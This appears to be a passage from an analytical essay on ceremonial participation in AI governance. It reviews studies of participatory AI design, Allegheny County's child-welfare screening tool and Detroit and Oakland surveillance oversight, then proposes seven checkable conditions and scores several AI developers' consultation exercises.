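Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, see a similar problem in safety work itself. Drawing on research into industrial disasters, they describe organisations that treat risk management as an end in itself. They call some auditing and documentation of AI models "risk-reduction rituals" that nobody has validated. In one of their examples, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for adding it to the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, pilots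 did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. Expert review can therefore be as ceremonial as a public forum if it examines the wrong thing or has no connection to the decision.

### Participation washing

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", which it identified in older fields. In international development, powerful agencies invited local communities to take part in schemes through manufactured consent. Some cities require a workshop before issuing a building permit, and these workshops can become performances in which the experts disregard residents' recommendations.

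Participation washing is a broader idea than ceremonial participation because it includes exploitation. Sloane and colleagues point out that millions of people take part in building AI by labelling images, generating data as they browse, or solving the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots. Many of them never agreed to this and receive nothing for it. Their participation is exploitative but not ceremonial, because their labels and clicks change the models. Participation can also be ceremonial without being exploitative, as when a company pays a panel generously and then ignores it.

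Sloane and colleagues recommend that companies ask participants for consent and pay them, design each consultation for its particular setting, and enter long-term partnerships only if they are genuine. They doubt that companies can form genuine long-term partnerships, and call design justice in a corporate setting almost an oxymoron. They argue from the history of design and give no figures on how often companies fall short of these recommendations.

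### How far participants get

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Fernando Delgado and three colleagues, is the original review behind the claim that most participatory AI projects only consult people. The researchers searched the proceedings of computing and AI conferences for papers describing the design of an AI system with participatory methods. They found 80, coded what participants could influence in each project, and interviewed 12 people who had written at least one of the papers.

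| What participants did | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Met the project team more than once | 18 |
| Helped to set the system's scope or purpose | 8 |
| Influenced the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Stayed involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Had the option of ruling out AI | 0 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because Delgado and colleagues collected papers about designing AI systems, and would probably have missed a project whose participants had talked the team out of using AI. The other figures are harder to discount. These teams had published their work as examples of participation, yet most had met their participants only once.

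Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, often choosing people who were easy to reach. Some teams used proxies, such as teachers for children or actors for patients, and one interviewee described recruiting colleagues with backgrounds similar to those of the intended users. Several interviewees defended limited participation as better than none. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that a token exercise can exploit participants and prevent a more serious one later.

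Academic projects may differ from commercial ones. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied commercial projects more directly in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them. They also read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside industry, 26 of which recommended involving outsiders in order to redistribute decision-making power. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason, while 58% wanted to understand people's needs and 48% wanted a more usable product.

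Companies mostly involved people who affected revenue. Typical users took part in 58% of cases, affected non-users in 11% and the general public in 4%. Yet 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, which is about 36 systems, and at most about five of those involved the public. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group they expected the system to affect. They found no significant difference, but the numbers are small enough that the test could have missed a modest one.

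Outsiders also became involved late. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, which come after someone has decided what to build. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement happened at later stages, and none had worked with users or affected non-users to decide a system's purpose. One interviewee reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

Much of this participation isn't ceremonial, because the companies wanted a product that people would buy and user testing probably improved it. It would become ceremonial if a company presented the same tests as public consent to the product's existence. The survey is an imperfect guide to the largest AI developers, since 99 of the 130 respondents came from an online platform for paid research participants.

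Staff at commercial AI labs gave an earlier, more candid picture in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023). Researchers at the institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed nine practitioners and three experts on participation between spring 2022 and winter 2022–23. The interviews took place just before the best-known experiments, OpenAI's grant programme and Anthropic's public constitution.

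The labs mostly consulted people at short notice and late in development, and often chose specialists in law, education or health over members of the public. One practitioner at a large company said that its outside experts signed confidentiality agreements and that their joint work became the company's property. One expert on participation called the industry's consultations "window dressing" and recalled meetings where the people in charge treated the expert's mere presence as approval. Some practitioners were so worried about doing harm that they wondered whether to skip engagement.

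Interviewees also doubted that the public could usefully comment on a general-purpose model with no particular use. Later exercises partly addressed this by asking people to compare a model's answers to specific prompts. The interviewees' complaints about incentives have held up better. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, just as technology companies were calling for AI to become more democratic.

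### Allegheny County's missing families

Public agencies leave better records than companies. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using an algorithm to score families reported to its child mistreatment hotline. The score helps staff decide whether to investigate. The county described its process as a model of responsible AI, with an outside ethical review and two evaluations.

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read 22 documents about the Allegheny tool and two police surveillance programmes, in Detroit and Oakland. They noted whose voice each document included, the words it used for the public's input and for the decision, where the input appeared, and what local groups had said elsewhere that the official record left out.

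The county's FAQ states that "Community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project" and mentions six meetings, three of them held early on to collect feedback from outside stakeholders. According to the county's process evaluation, these stakeholders were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations, a family court judge and the county's own staff. None of the documents mentions a family taking part. At the meetings, presenters reassured people that the tool used only data the county already held.

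Researchers who spoke to affected families separately heard a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of child abuse. This objection does not appear in the official documents, even as one the county considered and rejected. The ethical reviewers concentrated on accuracy and argued that using a less accurate tool would be hard to justify.

The professionals did contribute as participants. A separate study of the tool found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. The workers who used it reduced this to 9% by considering things the score missed. But caseworkers earn their living from the child welfare system, so they are less likely than families to ask whether the county should score poor people at all.

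The county's documents don't rule out that a parent attended one of the six meetings, and some of the advocacy groups may have raised the families' objection. But a family couldn't learn from the documents what had happened to that objection.

Pandey and Saxena call the general problem a "legibility trap". An institution accounts for participation by recording it in categories fixed before anyone speaks. A form with boxes for privacy concerns and suggested improvements has no place for "don't build this", so the objection that would most constrain the institution is also the most likely to go unrecorded. The same thing happened on a small scale in the 2023 exercise on AI risks, when moderators removed a participant's statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI.

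The Detroit case is less convincing as an example of ceremonial participation. In 2017 the police contract for facial recognition went ahead without public input or the city council's approval, so that failure was a lack of participation. In September 2020 the council heard residents' objections and then voted to extend the contract. Pandey and Saxena treat this as participation that the institution allowed but that had no effect. But the councillors could have voted no, so the residents seem to have lost a real decision, even if the council answered them poorly.

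### Seven conditions and how to check them

These studies suggest seven conditions that make participation ceremonial. Outsiders can check for each one without confidential information if the company publishes basic facts about the exercise.

| Condition | Sign an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The company has already decided | The contract, launch date or announcement is older than the first meeting |
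| The company chooses the question | The agenda contains nothing that participants added |
| Participants see no evidence | The company can't list the documents or test results it gave them |
| Nobody owes them a reply | The company set no deadline for answering before the exercise began |
| The company can dismiss the members | The terms of appointment let it close the body or stop the funding on its own |
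| Participants can't challenge the premise | "Don't build it" or "don't release it" was not a recorded option |
| The body ends at launch | It has no meetings or budget after the release |

Participation is ceremonial if the company has already made the decision and won't reopen it. None of the other conditions is enough by itself, because the company can still choose to listen, and some can be harmless. A narrow question that the company has left open is better than a broad one it has settled, and a company needs some way to remove a member who leaks secrets. A panel set up only to advise on a launch has no obvious reason to continue afterwards, although AI systems keep changing through updates and new uses, and decisions about those changes are usually the builder's again.

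The signs rely on dates, contracts and lists of options because attendance figures are easy to produce. Pandey and Saxena warn that an institution can keep ever more detailed records while filtering out the same objections. The decision register proposed in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) would be more useful because its dated entries would show whether a lab had decided before it consulted anyone. The paper calls on AI labs to publish the register with a map of how they govern themselves, and argues that this would tell competitors little about what the models can do. It also proposes that defence programmes register their decisions, with the existence of each entry made public even when its contents must stay secret.

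### Four cases scored

The table applies the seven conditions to Allegheny's tool and three exercises by AI developers. A "yes" means the condition was present, which is worse for the participants.

| Condition | Allegheny's screening tool | Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI | OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec study | Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already decided | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
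| Organiser chose the question | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| No evidence shared | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| No reply owed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organiser could dismiss members | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Premise off the table | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No role after launch | Unclear | Yes | Partly | No |
| **Clear "yes" answers** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Some of these scores are debatable. OpenAI's participants saw the model's answers but not the Model Spec, and someone else might count the answers as evidence. Groups that met once get a "yes" on dismissal because the organiser could choose not to invite them back. Meta's forum gets an "unclear" in the top row because Meta hasn't named the decisions the forum was meant to inform.

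The totals are a poor predictor of influence. OpenAI's study met four of the conditions and led the company to revise its Model Spec, because OpenAI had left the text open to change and chose to act on the findings. Meta's forum met five, but Meta's own overview lists no product change resulting from it. Anthropic's outside reviewers have by far the best access to evidence, but the chief executive has normally approved a report before they see it. METR's criticisms of the February report, for example, came too late to affect the model's release.

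In all four cases, the organiser was not obliged to reply to participants, though OpenAI still explained why it had turned down two of the proposals. The easiest improvement would be to promise a reply in advance, because the company already has to decide what to do with each recommendation and would only need to write down its reasons.

### Whether ceremonies gain force later

Defenders of modest beginnings can argue that ceremonial participation may gain real influence over time. A company that sets up a panel has publicly said it will listen, and outsiders can quote those statements when it doesn't. Staff who run the panel may also start to defend it. Nearly all of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees saw themselves as mediators who argued for users' interests inside their companies, and a public promise might help them make that case.

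Oakland offers the best support for this. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, the city council could approve a surveillance technology only after considering the commission's advice and finding that the benefits outweighed the costs. The city also adopted privacy principles written by a residents' group, which state that accountability takes more than being "a passive receptacle for feedback".

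In 2021 a local organisation, Secure Justice, sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission had requested. It could sue because the commission was backed by an ordinance. According to Pandey and Saxena, Oakland partly escaped the legibility trap because the power to refuse existed before any consultation, the commission was independent of the police, the city bore the burden of proof, and the police had to report every year. Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to chase missing documents.

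In Detroit, the campaign that lost the 2020 vote helped bring about an ordinance the following year. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police define. Tawana Petty, one of the leading campaigners, said she was "beyond exhausted" by then. Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people to testify and then not answering them is a harm separate from that of a bad decision. A company that hopes its panel will gain influence over time should take into account the harm to its early members.

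In both cities the force came from a law that people had campaigned for outside the consultation. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a public code but no such law or sanctions behind it, and its members cleaned up more slowly than other companies.

AI developers' public statements may carry some legal weight, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI could test this. SB 53 gives the state a stronger basis for enforcement against the largest developers because it requires them to follow their published safety frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to answer its panel within 60 days, the state could enforce that promise, though the fines are small.

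The wording of a commitment also has to be specific enough that a breach would be clear. Google DeepMind's commitment to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate" is almost impossible to violate. Meta has to respond publicly to its Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, so anyone can tell when a response is late.

### What the grades miss

Several organisations grade AI governance, and some grades touch on participation. For the *2026 Summer AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, seven experts gave nine developers letter grades on 37 indicators in six areas. The full version, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". This rewards a company for working with specialists, which is worth doing but gives affected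 people no role.

Other grades reward disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for informing outsiders about its governance, because it had outlined a process without naming the bodies involved. The developer could have raised that score by naming its committees, without including anyone new in its decisions.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which grades governments, scores separately whether civil society groups helped draft AI policy, whether the policy provides for their continuing involvement, and whether that involvement is working in practice. It halves the score for a policy's provisions if the policy is still a draft. Graders of AI developers could usefully score written commitments and practice separately too, but a committee that meets every month and never changes anything would still count as working.

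A better grade would count how often outsiders changed a company's plans. If one developer adopts 30 of 40 recommendations but had already planned 28 of those 30, its count is two. If another adopts three of ten and had planned none of them, its count is three.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations adopted | 30 of 40 (75%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Unplanned recommendations adopted | 2 of 12 (17%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

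The first developer looks far more responsive until the grader discounts what it would have done anyway. Graders could make this calculation only if each company published its plan before its panel met. A company might then publish a deliberately bad plan so that it could look responsive by abandoning it. Comparing the plan with the company's previous products would expose the crudest attempts.
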